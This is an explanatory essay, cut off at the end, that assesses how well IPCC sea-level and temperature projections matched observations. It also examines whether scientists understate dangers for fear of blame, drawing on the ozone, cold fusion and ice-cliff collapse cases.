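This time the individual contributions to sea-level rise also agree with the projections, with no gap like the 2 cm one in 1996. Slangen, Palmer and colleagues found in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* that the measured contributions of Antarctica, Greenland and expanding seawater all lie near the centre of the 2013 projections. Glaciers lie towards the bottom of their range, and water moved between land and sea, for instance by pumping groundwater or filling reservoirs, is at the top of its range.

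Models have also become better at reproducing past sea-level rise. Slangen and colleagues cite a 2019 IPCC special report, which found that models could explain 51 per cent of the rise measured from 1901 to 1990, 91 per cent from 1971 to 2015 and 99 per cent from 2006 to 2015.

The test was easier than it looks, though, because the projections start in 2007 but the IPCC published them in 2013, when about half of the twelve years had already passed. Some of the people who tested the projections also had a stake in the result. John Church, the first-named author of the 2013 sea-level chapter, co-wrote both of these comparisons, and critics of the IPCC wrote many of the earlier ones.

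*A comparison between regional sea level projections and observations* (2026) covers a longer period, 2007 to 2022. The IPCC's 2013 projection for those years was 4.0 mm a year, slightly above the 3.7 measured by satellite. The gap is small and depends on how natural swings are filtered out, since three methods give observed rates from 3.5 to 4.1. The projections are too high in some seas and too low in others. For water added by melting ice and other land sources, they are mostly too high, at 2.3 mm a year against a measured 1.8. But the measured parts add up to only 2.5 mm a year, well short of the measured total, so at least one of the data sets is missing something. The comparison of parts is therefore only weak evidence that the IPCC no longer understates ice loss.

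In the most recent estimates, from Forster and colleagues, sea level rose by an average of 3.40 mm a year from 1993 to 2025, 3.66 mm a year from 2006 and 3.84 mm a year from 2018. The rise is speeding up, although the last figure covers only seven years and could be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.7. From 2024 to 2025 the sea rose just 0.4 mm, as El Niño gave way to a weak La Niña and rainfall patterns shifted. The previous year's edition had put the rate since 2006 at 3.91. Most of the drop to 3.66 comes from adding that year of slow rise, and the rest from a revision of the whole satellite record back to 1993. A drop of a quarter of a millimetre is large when people judge projections right or wrong by half a millimetre.

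The projected acceleration is harder to check against observations than the projected speed. Wang and colleagues found that the yearly rise was growing by 0.05 to 0.09 mm each year. For 2007 to 2032, the 2013 projections imply growth of about 0.04 mm under low emissions, 0.05 mm under medium and 0.07 mm under high. The observed figures are towards the top of the projected range or above it, but their margins of error are wide enough to be consistent with all three projections.

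### Temperature

Rahmstorf and colleagues found 0.33°C of warming in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the range projected in the IPCC's 2001 report. They could not tell whether the cause was natural variation, less cooling from airborne particles than expected, or an underestimate of the climate's sensitivity. Carbon dioxide levels followed the projection almost exactly, but partly because errors about industrial emissions and about how much carbon the land and sea absorb happened to offset each other.

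Scores like this are sensitive to technical choices. When the data for 2010 arrived, the researchers redrew their graphs and lengthened the smoothing from 11 years to 15 to get a nearly straight trend from 1990, as Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* explains. The choice of baseline also matters, and IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the 2021 report, devotes a figure to its effect. The 2012 paper by Rahmstorf and his co-authors adjusted for short-term influences such as El Niño and the solar cycle, and found that the projections in the 2001 and 2007 reports matched the warming very closely.

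The 2013 report made a more specific forecast, quoted in Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations*, that the average temperature for 2016 to 2035 would likely be 0.3 to 0.7°C above the average for 1986 to 2005. Forster and colleagues put the first half of that period, 2016 to 2025, at 1.26°C above the late nineteenth century. The baseline years were about 0.7°C above it, so the first decade was about 0.56°C above the baseline. Forster and colleagues also estimate that human activity is now warming the planet by 0.27°C a decade. If that rate continues, the second decade will be about 0.83°C above the baseline, and the full period will average about 0.7°C above it, at the top of the forecast range.

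That would not be a failure, since "likely" allows for a one in three chance of landing outside the range altogether. But together with the early result for the 2001 report, it suggests that when the IPCC's recent temperature projections are wrong, they are slightly too low. The 2021 report fits this pattern. It put human-caused warming over 2010 to 2019 at 0.2°C a decade, and the same calculation with current data and methods gives 0.26°C. About half of that difference is rounding, since today's way of combining the 2021 results would have given 0.23°C.

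### The score by quantity

| IPCC report | Quantity and period | Projected | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Sea level and temperature, to the mid-2000s | Middle forecast | Below it, for both | High |
| 1996 | Sea level, 30 years | Almost 8 cm | 9 cm | Slightly low |
| 1996 | Ice sheets' share of that rise | More than 2 cm less than observed | | Low |
| 2001 | Sea level, 1993 to 2006 | Under 2 mm a year | 3.3, or about 3.0 on current data | Low |
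| 2001 | Temperature, 1990 to 2006 | A range | 0.33°C, in its upper part | Right |
| 2007 | Arctic summer sea ice, 2007 | Model range | Below the worst case | Loss too low |
| 2013 | Sea level, 2007 to 2018 | 3.8 to 3.9 mm a year | 3.8 to 4.0 | Right |
| 2013 | Sea level, 2007 to 2022 | 4.0 mm a year | 3.7 | Slightly high |
| 2013 | Temperature, 2016 to 2035 | 0.3 to 0.7°C | On course for about 0.7 | Upper edge |

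The projections that turned out seriously too low were for sea level and ice, in the reports of 1996 to 2007. Brysse and colleagues wrote just as that period was ending, when they had four reports to assess, three of which were too low on sea level. The pattern looks weaker today. A general preference for milder projections should also have pushed temperature projections well below the measurements, but it has hardly done so. The sea-level scores are also not independent, since they all concern the same ocean and mostly rely on the same satellites.

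### Why a good match says little about the tail

All of these comparisons test the best estimate, or at most the middle of the range. The danger in West Antarctica lies in unlikely, extreme outcomes, which one to three decades of ordinary sea-level rise barely test.

Suppose two panels publish the same best estimate, but one thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that rapid ice loss will begin within 30 years and the other thinks 15 per cent. If 30 years pass without it, someone who began by trusting the panels equally should favour the first by only 54 to 46, because the first had given this outcome a probability of 98 per cent and the second 85 per cent. If both panels had expected no rapid ice loss before 2050, a perfect record up to 2026 would give no reason to favour either, even if they disagreed completely about the second half of the century.

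The 2013 report said that only a collapse of the parts of Antarctica that rest on rock below sea level could push sea-level rise this century substantially above its likely range. It had medium confidence that a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre. No such collapse has yet shown up in the sea-level record, so the close match between projected and observed rise from 2007 to 2018 doesn't test the report's judgement of how likely a collapse is or how much it would add. Wang and colleagues take the match as grounds for confidence in near-term projections, but say it leaves open how much ice sheets will speed up the rise late in the century.

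Models can also agree about the past because researchers fitted them to it. In a September 2026 preprint, *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*, Nauels, Möller and colleagues compared seven fast, simplified models of sea level. The models roughly agree on how much expanding seawater and glaciers add to sea level, but largely because they share formulas and calibration data. Under medium emissions, their central estimate for 2300 is a rise of 2.1 m, with a range from 1 m to 11 m, and Antarctica accounts for most of the disagreement.

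Evidence about the risk of extreme sea-level rise has to come from the ice itself. Early satellite measurements of gravity showed that East Antarctica, the larger part of the continent, was roughly in balance, neither gaining nor losing much ice. By 2025 they showed some sectors losing ice, including the basin that feeds the Totten and Denman glaciers, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal. A paper published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in April 2026 argues that ice-sheet models still cannot capture some processes, and that it may be necessary to plan for at least a metre of sea-level rise this century. This account of the paper comes from *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, which campaigns for emission cuts. The paper's argument is still the right kind, because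 thirty years of accurate projections of total sea-level rise cannot show that the models capture every process that could cause an extreme rise.

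## Why would scientists fear a false alarm more than a missed one?

Some professions have settled which mistake to fear more. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, takes two examples from fellow philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors investigate many healthy people to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, while courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting an innocent one. Brysse and colleagues think that scientists behave like courts even when their subject is closer to an emergency, partly because of values they learn from each other and partly because they expect attacks from outsiders.

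### Restraint and the burden of proof

The sociologist Robert Merton listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who challenges established knowledge. Brysse and colleagues add values such as self-control and dispassion. Scientists believe that emotion clouds judgement, and a prediction that the sea will rise by metres stirs emotion. The prediction therefore feels unscientific before anyone has examined it, and its author risks losing the respect of colleagues, on which a scientific career depends. Brysse and colleagues suspect that women who warn of danger are penalised more, because colleagues may be quicker to dismiss them as emotional, but leave the question to future research.

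The argument depends on scientists' aversion to emotion as well as on the burden of proof, because the burden of proof alone slows change in both directions. A scientist who announced that West Antarctica was far more stable than anyone had thought would bear it too. Brysse and colleagues use climate sensitivity to illustrate the slowness. Once early estimates settle at 3°C, that figure tends to stay until someone has strong evidence against it. In 2005 an experiment that ran simplified climate models a very large number of times gave a probability of nearly 5 per cent that the true figure exceeds 8°C. The IPCC did little in its 2007 report to work out what such a high value would mean. That fits a dislike of drama, but experts who distrusted the simplified models would have done the same.

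No industry stood to lose from the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, but geologists had their own reason to resist it. In the nineteenth century their field had learned to explain the Earth by slow processes, and many geologists associated sudden catastrophes with miracles and the clergy. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, an early supporter of the meteorite hypothesis, complained in 1994 that colleagues treated gradual change as part of the definition of science. On the other side, Anthony Hallam wrote in 1981 that geologists should thoroughly explore environmental changes recorded in the rocks before invoking "strange happenings in outer space", for which independent evidence is much harder to find.

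Hallam's reason is reasonable, because a geologist can examine rocks more easily than a collision 66 million years ago. The case shows that scientists can resist a dramatic claim without outside pressure, but not whether they do so from distaste for drama or from a preference for causes they know how to study. It also depends on geology's particular history. Brysse and colleagues concede that physicists and chemists don't share that history, and appeal instead to the general values of science to explain why those fields should behave the same way.

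### The ozone hole that did not form

In January 1992, NASA scientists flying over the Arctic found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a sign that a lot of ozone could break down once sunlight returned in spring. On 3 February they told the press that a major ozone hole, like the one over Antarctica, could develop within months. Some of the key reactions take place on cloud particles that form only in extreme cold, and the late winter was warmer than expected. Without the clouds, ozone fell by less than the scientists had feared.

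The conservative press was harsh. In May, a *Washington Times* editorial accused people at NASA of creating a panic to serve "ideological environmentalism". A *Wall Street Journal* reporter called the episode another blow to NASA's credibility. Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at another US government agency, implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". An unnamed NASA spokesman said NASA would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010 to 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, Arctic ozone did fall to its lowest recorded level, leaving a hole comparable to those in some Antarctic years.

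Much of this criticism was outcome bias. NASA had said that a hole could form, the chemistry behind the warning was sound, and nobody could know in early February how cold the next weeks would be. The *Washington Times* also made fairer complaints, that NASA had gone to the press without peer review and in an alarmist tone. A critic could have made those on 4 February, before anyone knew whether a hole would form.

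Outcome bias especially hurts people who warn of unlikely dangers. Suppose an agency issues 20 warnings about unrelated dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening. On average, one will happen. The chance that none does is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so more than a third of agencies that estimated these risks accurately would appear to have issued only false alarms. A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the disaster.

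The ozone case is limited evidence for understatement. It shows that a false alarm brought public punishment and that one spokesman promised more caution about press releases, but not that NASA's scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss afterwards.

### What happened to Ben Santer

The IPCC first attributed global warming to human activity in its 1995 report, in a chapter whose lead author was the climate scientist Ben Santer. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to that report and the next, told Brysse that industry had "absolutely vilified" Santer, and that this made scientists on later assessments much more cautious. Harris also thought each IPCC report had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities.

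This is the most direct testimony that an attack changed what scientists wrote, but it comes from one man describing his colleagues. The IPCC strengthened its conclusion on Santer's subject. In 2001 it judged that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" due to greenhouse gases, and in 2007 it raised that to "very likely". Fear may still have affected statements about extreme outcomes, where the evidence was weaker and authors had more freedom to say less.

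Jonathan Shanklin told Brysse that the scientists' best guesses were often worse than the published ones. He attributed this to the "crying wolf principle", that if you cry wolf too often, nobody believes you any more, "and the sky does fall in". Brysse and colleagues noticed that he had combined two stories. The boy who cried wolf loses his credibility, so nobody comes when there is a real wolf, whereas the animals who believe Chicken Little panic and a fox eats them. A panel might therefore hold back a warning to keep its credibility for later, or because it expects people to act on a mistaken one. Brysse and colleagues ask what credibility is for if scientists don't use it to alert people to real hazards.

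Brysse and colleagues don't think outside pressure is the main cause of scientists' caution, since scientists have often stood up to it. But the attacks push in the same direction as scientists' own values, so a scientist who softens a conclusion for fear of critics can sincerely believe she is being objective. They also know of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left attacked scientists for too little drama. Other scientists did criticize the IPCC over its 2007 sea-level range, but mainly in journals and over the treatment of uncertainty, which is milder than an editorial accusing you of manufacturing a panic.

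### Criticism from one side only

Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, describe how attacks can bias a whole field even if they frighten no one. Critics with money and a stake in the result challenge every alarming finding but not the reassuring ones. Scientists try to be fair and take the objections seriously, so the alarming findings get a thorough check, which many fail, while the reassuring ones pass unexamined.

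In an invented example, a hundred equally good studies estimate future sea-level rise, half at 60 cm and half at 40 cm, for an average of 50 cm. Critics examine only the 60 cm studies and find flaws that lead scientists to set aside 20 of them. The 40 cm studies have just as many flaws, but nobody checks them. That leaves 30 high and 50 low estimates, so the average falls to 47.5 cm even though every scientist involved has behaved well.

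The direction of the bias depends on who funds the criticism. Freudenburg and Muselli take the idea from the historian Paul Hirt, who studied estimates of how much timber loggers could sustainably cut on US public land. The logging industry, often allied with the Forest Service, supported research that favoured more logging and hired skilled experts to attack the rest. The accepted estimates were more than twice as high as later researchers found credible. If campaigners with similar resources attacked only reassuring findings, the same mechanism would lead scientists to overstate danger.

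Freudenburg and Muselli then tested the idea on climate science. They collected 137 articles about new climate findings, published in four large American newspapers from 1998 to 2002 and in 2008. An earlier study had found that these newspapers presented climate science as more disputed than it was, so any slant should have worked against the hypothesis. In 117 articles the new findings were worse than the scientific consensus of the time, in 15 they were roughly as expected, and in 5 they were better.

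A ratio of more than 20 to 1 is striking, but it is weak evidence that one-sided criticism made the consensus lag behind the research. Newspapers would have carried the same stories if the consensus had lagged for any other reason. Editors also like bad news, and Freudenburg and Muselli acknowledge that a finding gets more attention when it departs from earlier estimates. They advise caution and ask for tests by other methods.

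The climate critics also worked differently from the logging industry's experts. Of 141 English-language books sceptical about environmental problems, 130 came from conservative think tanks, while a review of 928 abstracts of journal papers on climate change found none that disputed the consensus. If most of the attack took place outside the journals, it would have biased the science mainly by making scientists fear the public reaction.

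### Rewards for alarm

Scientists also have reasons to overstate danger, and someone who raises an alarm rarely pays for the response. After James Hansen and his colleagues published their 1981 paper on carbon dioxide, the scientist S. I. Rasool wrote that some researchers felt compelled to stress the worst case to get the attention of those who control funding. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider admitted that winning media coverage means offering "scary scenarios" and making little mention of doubts. Critics often quote this as a confession and leave out the end of the passage, where he says that each scientist must balance being effective and being honest, and hopes "that means being both". Even read in full, the passage describes a real temptation to exaggerate.

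*Scientific Reticence* (Hansen, 2017) gives the opposite account of who got funding. The Department of Energy managers who withdrew $230,000 a year from Hansen's group cited published criticisms of the 1981 paper. He thought other researchers' grants made it clear that scientists had better prospects if they stressed uncertainty and the need for more research. Both accounts could be true of different times and agencies, and neither Hansen nor Rasool was a neutral witness.

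Better evidence comes from 1989, when the journal *Science* reported on the reaction to Hansen's testimony in Congress that greenhouse gases were already affecting the climate. One scientist said that in a secret ballot most people at the meeting would say the greenhouse warming was probably there. Another was bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". These statements, made at the time, describe a gap between private belief and public speech. They don't show that his colleagues were wrong to be careful about his projections. Hansen's 1988 model reached 1°C of warming about five years before the real world did, because its climate sensitivity was 4.2°C when the best estimate was close to 3°C.

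### Experiments on people who might warn

Unlike interviews and anecdotes, an experiment can separate fear of blame from honest doubt by presenting everyone with the same danger and changing only the risk to their reputation. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Crying wolf*, a working paper covering ten studies and 5,342 people.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks. In the scenario, they believed there was a 5 per cent chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could warn society and recommend spending 10 billion dollars on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus never emerged, the money would be wasted. The researchers told half that a warning would carry their name, and the other half that it would be anonymous. Decision-makers would take it seriously either way.

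Warning was clearly worthwhile in this scenario. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5 per cent chance of that means 100,000 expected deaths, so the vaccine would cost 100,000 dollars per expected death averted. Yet an expert who recommends the vaccine has a 95 per cent chance of looking wrong.

Another study compared a storm that had a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99 per cent chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost equal. The 539 participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn people anonymously. The study also asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning the public and government about AI over the next five years. Some of the dangers were unlikely but severe and others likely but moderate, and the scenario treated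 both as equally important to prepare for.

| Who | Question | Average answers |
|---|---|---|
| 397 Americans | Willingness to warn of the virus | 4.56 if named, 5.25 if anonymous |
| The same | Concern about blame | 4.12 if named, 2.90 if anonymous |
| 539 Americans | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 for the unlikely storm, 3.24 for the likely one |
| The same | Fear of blame | 4.39 for the unlikely storm, 3.65 for the likely one |
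| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 for the unlikely danger, 2.96 for the likely one |

The effect also appeared among 498 elected local officials in the US, who imagined warning of a loss of revenue, though in that group it was modest, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they were warning about. Caviola and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one doing so, and when the danger was speculative and lacked objective evidence.

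The participants had reason to worry. In a further study, people judged a decision to warn to be less justified if the danger did not appear, even though the warner had known the same facts in both cases. Judges and lawyers, whose work is to assess conduct fairly, made the same mistake.

### From imagined warnings to real panels

The researchers randomly assigned people to the named and anonymous versions, so they can be confident that being named reduced willingness to warn. The size of the effect is less impressive, since even people who would be named in the virus study leaned slightly towards warning, averaging just above 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale. The average doesn't show how many would stay silent, and people may be poor at predicting their own courage.

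The bigger difficulty is that participants in the experiments already knew the probability and only had to decide whether to speak. An assessment panel has to work out the probability first, and is expected to report it. The experiments could explain a low sea-level range only if fear of blame changed the estimate as well as the willingness to publish it. Shanklin believed that something like this happened, but these experiments don't test it. The results for AI researchers are even less direct evidence, because the researchers were asked how worried they would be about criticism, not what they would do about it.

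The experiments are also in tension with a suggestion by Brysse and colleagues in the 2013 paper that the tendency to err towards less drama might be stronger in groups than in individuals. Caviola and colleagues found that people are more willing to warn when they have company, because they share the blame. If that holds for panels, scientists should be more willing to warn as members of one, and any extra caution would have to come from something else, such as the need to agree on a text.

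Some evidence comes from people whose job is to raise alarms. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* describes a survey of field epidemiologists, who investigate disease outbreaks. Of about 56 respondents, 24 said that fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on whether people reported an outbreak, and 22 said the same of pressure not to report. However, part of that fear is about being blamed for the outbreak itself. An official who hides a real outbreak for that reason has a different motive from one who fears raising a false alarm.

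### Does crying wolf really cost trust?

Scientists who hold back to protect their credibility may be right that false alarms damage it. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people received advice on when to salt roads against ice. When the advice contained nine more false alarms than a reference level of 29 in 45 recommendations, people trusted it less and made decisions that earned them less virtual money.

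In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University argue that forecasting the end of the world can be counterproductive, because nobody can ever observe such a forecast coming true and so the public sees only the failures.

This is a good reason not to present disasters as certain, but not a reason to leave them out. In the salting experiment, telling people the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. Some people will still judge a panel by the outcome if it publishes a probability, but fair-minded readers will have a way to check its forecasts.

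### Topics that damage those who study them

Price is concerned with what happens before there is any finding to publish. In 2012 he, the astronomer Martin Rees and others were planning a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. When Price remarked that some of the topics seemed "a bit flakey", Rees agreed and said that was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined because of their reputation.

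Price calls this a reputation trap. A subject becomes disreputable, and so does anyone who approaches it with an open mind. Respectable scientists stay away, so the only people with evidence are those whom nobody trusts. A panel that reviews published research will then find little to review. Price accepts that the stigma usually helps keep science stable, and that most fringe ideas deserve to fail. He objects to it when wrongly dismissing an idea would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it. He calls his rule "high stakes/low bar", and suggests taking an idea seriously once its probability reaches about 5 per cent.

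Price's main example is cold fusion, the claim by Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons in 1989 that nuclear fusion could take place at around room temperature. Most laboratories that tried failed to reproduce it. Price thinks scientists went on ignoring new results because those early failures had convinced them the field was pseudoscience. He reports that a physicist vetoed his essay on the subject for an anthology of Australian science writing. A US Navy chief scientist said that others who had tried such work considered it "a career ender".

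Cold fusion is an awkward example, because the majority seems to have been right about the physics. Google spent 10 million dollars investigating it from 2015 and found no sign of the original effect. Price had bet on two supposed cold fusion devices, and in 2019 three physicists ruled against him, finding that neither had been shown to be more likely real than not. Even so, in 2022 he put the odds at 80 per cent or more that a Japanese company was producing heat by cold fusion. Someone determined not to be put off by a field's reputation can end up trusting its insiders too much.

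Price can reply that the field deserved a look even if the claim was false. A 10-million-dollar search with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success would be worth funding if success were worth more than 10 billion dollars, and cheap clean energy would be worth far more. But this reasoning also favours any far-fetched idea that promises a large enough reward. Price's 5 per cent threshold is meant to prevent that, but the two sides disagree about the probability itself. He asks outsiders to defer to the better-informed people in the field, most of whom are there because they believe in it.

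His argument about insults is stronger. Words such as "crank" attack a person's standing without answering the argument, and they work just as well when the person is right. *Big bang, low bar* similarly warns decision-makers to treat it as a danger sign if they find themselves disrespecting a messenger because they dislike the message. That advice would have been useful to Santer's and Hansen's critics, though it doesn't show whether a particular messenger is correct.

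Scientists resisted cold fusion, which promised abundant clean energy, as firmly as geologists had resisted the meteorite. If they distrust surprising claims, whether the news is good or bad, they will understate a danger only where the surprising claims are alarming, as with ice sheets, and will be just as slow to accept that a feared danger is smaller than they thought.

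## Is it fear of drama, or a preference for what can be calculated?

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls the evidence for the least-drama hypothesis "weak tea". He accepts that scientists made missteps in writing the IPCC's reports, but he thinks the 2007 ice-sheet decision and the 1992 ozone warning show faults other than a fear of drama. In his view, scientists trusted quantitative reasoning over qualitative reasoning and did not make clear enough that some forecasts were conditional.

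A panel that fears drama leaves out alarming possibilities, while one that prefers numbers leaves out whatever nobody can calculate, alarming or not. In 2007 rapid ice loss was both alarming and beyond what the models could calculate, so either habit would have excluded the same high-end outcomes.

### Dramatic forecasts in both directions

Schmidt points out that many scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions. In the 2010s two Arctic researchers, Peter Wadhams and Wieslaw Maslowski, forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. Schmidt, one of their critics, says they had only extended an exponential curve, with no physics to explain why the ice should follow it. The record low of 2012 still stood in 2025. In 2008 Noel Keenlyside and colleagues made a dramatic forecast in the other direction, that the world was about to cool, which Schmidt also thinks had a weak basis.

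The Arctic forecasts are weak evidence against the least-drama hypothesis, because Brysse and colleagues describe a tendency with individual exceptions, and Wadhams and Maslowski were not writing for a panel. The cooling forecast is more useful, because critics rejected its reassuring claim on the same grounds as an alarming one. But Schmidt took part in these arguments and chose the examples himself.

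He also complains that the hypothesis is hard to refute. If scientists deny being reticent, a believer can reply that reticent scientists would deny it, and anyone convinced of a particular catastrophe can dismiss the experts who doubt it. The complaint is fair about denials, but they aren't the only evidence. Shanklin and Harris, who had both worked on ozone, told Brysse that their colleagues did hold back.

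### An omission that made the danger look larger

In 2019 the writer Eugene Linden argued in the *New York Times* that scientists had badly underestimated climate change. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collects replies from climate researchers. Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, accused Linden of picking out the low predictions. She mentioned a 1979 estimate by Hansen and others of about 3°C of warming by 2035, which will probably prove much too high.

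The IPCC's 1990 report forecast too much warming. Alexis Berg of Harvard believed this was partly because its models left out airborne particles, which cool the planet. If he is right, scientists omitted a process they could not yet represent, and this time the omission made the danger look larger. That fits Schmidt's explanation well, whereas fear of drama should have made the authors keen to find something that would lower the forecast.

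Berg also explained why early predictions about polar ice were too low. Scientists knew very little about ice sheets, "and thus predictions were very cautious". But ignorance could equally have led them to publish a wide range. Lauren Simkins of the University of Virginia wrote that scientists thought Antarctica stable in the 1990s largely because they lacked measurements of the whole continent. Neither a dislike of drama nor a liking for numbers fully explains this habit of treating unmeasured change as no change.

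Schmidt's own example of a surprise, the Antarctic ozone hole, isn't explained by a preference for what can be calculated either. Chemists could have included the reactions they left out, but they wrongly judged them unimportant.

### The ice cliffs

If scientists strongly feared drama, we would expect them to be reluctant to consider alarming results. The dispute over collapsing ice cliffs tests this. When a floating ice shelf breaks up, it can leave a cliff of ice at the water's edge. If the cliff is tall enough, it collapses under its own weight. If the ice is thicker inland, each collapse may expose a taller cliff, which collapses in turn. Glaciologists call this runaway retreat marine ice cliff instability, and nobody has yet seen it happen.

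In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published projections from an Antarctic ice-sheet model that included cliff collapse. They ran 64 versions with different settings for how fast the ocean melts the ice, how easily ice shelves break up and how fast cliffs can collapse. They kept the versions that reproduced Antarctica's contribution to high sea levels in two warm periods, one about 3 million years ago and one more than 115,000 years ago. With some choices of method, the projections showed Antarctica alone raising sea level by more than a metre on average by 2100 under very high emissions. McSweeney (2019) recalls in *Studies shed new light on Antarctica's future contribution to sea level rise* that the study, published in *Nature*, "grabbed headlines".

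The figure depended heavily on ancient sea levels that nobody knows well. Requiring the model to produce 10 to 20 metres of sea-level rise from Antarctica in the older warm period, rather than 5 to 15, raised the projection for 2100 by up to 40 cm.

In *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability*, Edwards, Brandon and colleagues (2019) used the 64 runs to build an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in for the ice model, which let them try far more combinations of settings. They also required each version to match satellite measurements from 1992 to 2017. Under very high emissions, the most likely Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 45 cm.

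The distribution was lopsided, with mostly low values and a long tail of high ones. Other researchers had taken the average and spread from DeConto and Pollard's highest set of results and assumed a symmetrical bell curve, which gave a 65 per cent chance that Antarctica would add more than a metre to sea level. Edwards and colleagues put the chance at 36 per cent. The bell curve overstated the risk in the strict sense, because the lopsidedness was already visible in the original simulations.

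A 36 per cent chance of a metre is still alarming, but it applies only if cliffs collapse in the way the model assumes. Without cliff collapse, the emulator gave at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 43 cm. Almost all the risk of a metre therefore depends on whether the mechanism is real. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it is would put the risk at about 3.6 per cent (0.10 × 36).

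Evidence from the past cannot settle the question of cliff collapse, because 55 per cent of the emulated versions with it matched the two warm periods and the satellite record, as did 51 per cent of those without it. Stokes and colleagues, who include DeConto, call the mechanism debated but note that it has helped models explain high sea levels in the past.

### What later work did to the 2016 projection

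Most modelling since then has lowered the estimated risk. MIT News reported in 2019 that a 90-metre cliff would collapse entirely only if the ice shelf in front of it broke up within hours, which nobody has observed in modern times. DeConto and Pollard later cut their own projection for 2100 from about a metre to about 35 cm, according to *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024).

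Only one ice-sheet model had produced projections with runaway cliff collapse before Morlighem and colleagues used three others to study Thwaites, a large West Antarctic glacier. They removed its entire floating ice shelf at once, which leaves the tallest possible cliff, and ran the models for 100 years. The front hardly moved. In a second experiment, they made the glacier retreat for 50 years into a deeper basin before removing the shelf, and the cliff soon stabilised again. Once the shelf had gone, the glacier sped up and stretched, which thinned the ice and lowered the cliff.

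The researchers call these worst-case scenarios, but they also call their rule for cliff collapse "conservative", meaning that it probably makes cliffs too stable. Under the rule, a cliff shorter than 135 metres never collapses. The researchers found that the collapse rate would have to be 25 times higher to start an unstoppable retreat. This is less reassuring if shorter cliffs also collapse, because the rule keeps their collapse rate at zero however much the rate is multiplied.

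Shorter cliffs do collapse. In *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving*, Needell, Walker and Bassis (2025) gathered 15,015 measurements of cliff height around Antarctica and Greenland. Sixteen glaciers had cliffs above 90 metres, and four of these had retreated and been measured often enough to show how fast the ice was breaking off. Cliffs of around 100 metres lost ice more than three times as fast as DeConto and Pollard's rule predicts. Yet none of the four went into runaway retreat, because the ice thinned and the ice behind it was not much thicker. Needell and colleagues warn that cliffs elsewhere could form in front of ice that thickens more steeply.

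*Science* published the finished study in October 2026. An MIT News article, *Satellite data reveal how Antarctica's ice cliffs behave over time* (Chu, 2026), reports both the faster collapse and the recovery.

Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, applied the 2016 rule in a finer-grained model. Tall cliffs on fast glaciers retreated briefly and then recovered. In slow-flowing areas with cliffs above 80 metres, the rule produced a retreat that is not happening in Antarctica. The rule may be too slow for some cliffs and too fast for others, which suggests that height alone is a poor guide to how fast a cliff retreats.

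These studies are not fully independent, because Jeremy Bassis worked on both the 2024 modelling and the cliff measurements, and Hilmar Gudmundsson worked on both the 2024 and 2026 modelling. Bassis's involvement also counts in Schmidt's favour, since Bassis published a reassuring result from models and then measurements showing that the models' rule was too mild.

Fear of drama doesn't seem to explain how scientists treated the 2016 projection. A major journal published it, and the critics gave statistical and physical reasons for lowering it. The IPCC's 2021 report presented a projection with cliff collapse as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", separate from its main range. Richard Alley, who had defended leaving faster ice flow out of the 2007 range, co-wrote a paper on cliff collapse with DeConto and Pollard before the 2016 projection. He doesn't seem to have minded an alarming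 mechanism once it could be modeled.

However, scrutiny can be one-sided even when every criticism is sound. Nobody intended a bias, but Edwards and colleagues could test only slower cliff collapse than DeConto and Pollard had assumed, not faster, because their emulator did not extend beyond the original range of settings. Needell's measurements later showed that this was a real gap.

Antarctic research still produces alarming surprises. UC Irvine (2026) announced a model of the Thwaites glacier in which warm seawater reaches a larger area beneath the ice. The model projects up to 30 mm of sea-level rise from Thwaites by 2100 even without further warming, twice the previous estimates. This surprise came from a calculation, and the researchers' own university described it in a headline as "worse than thought".

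### Attention, money and Schneider's bind

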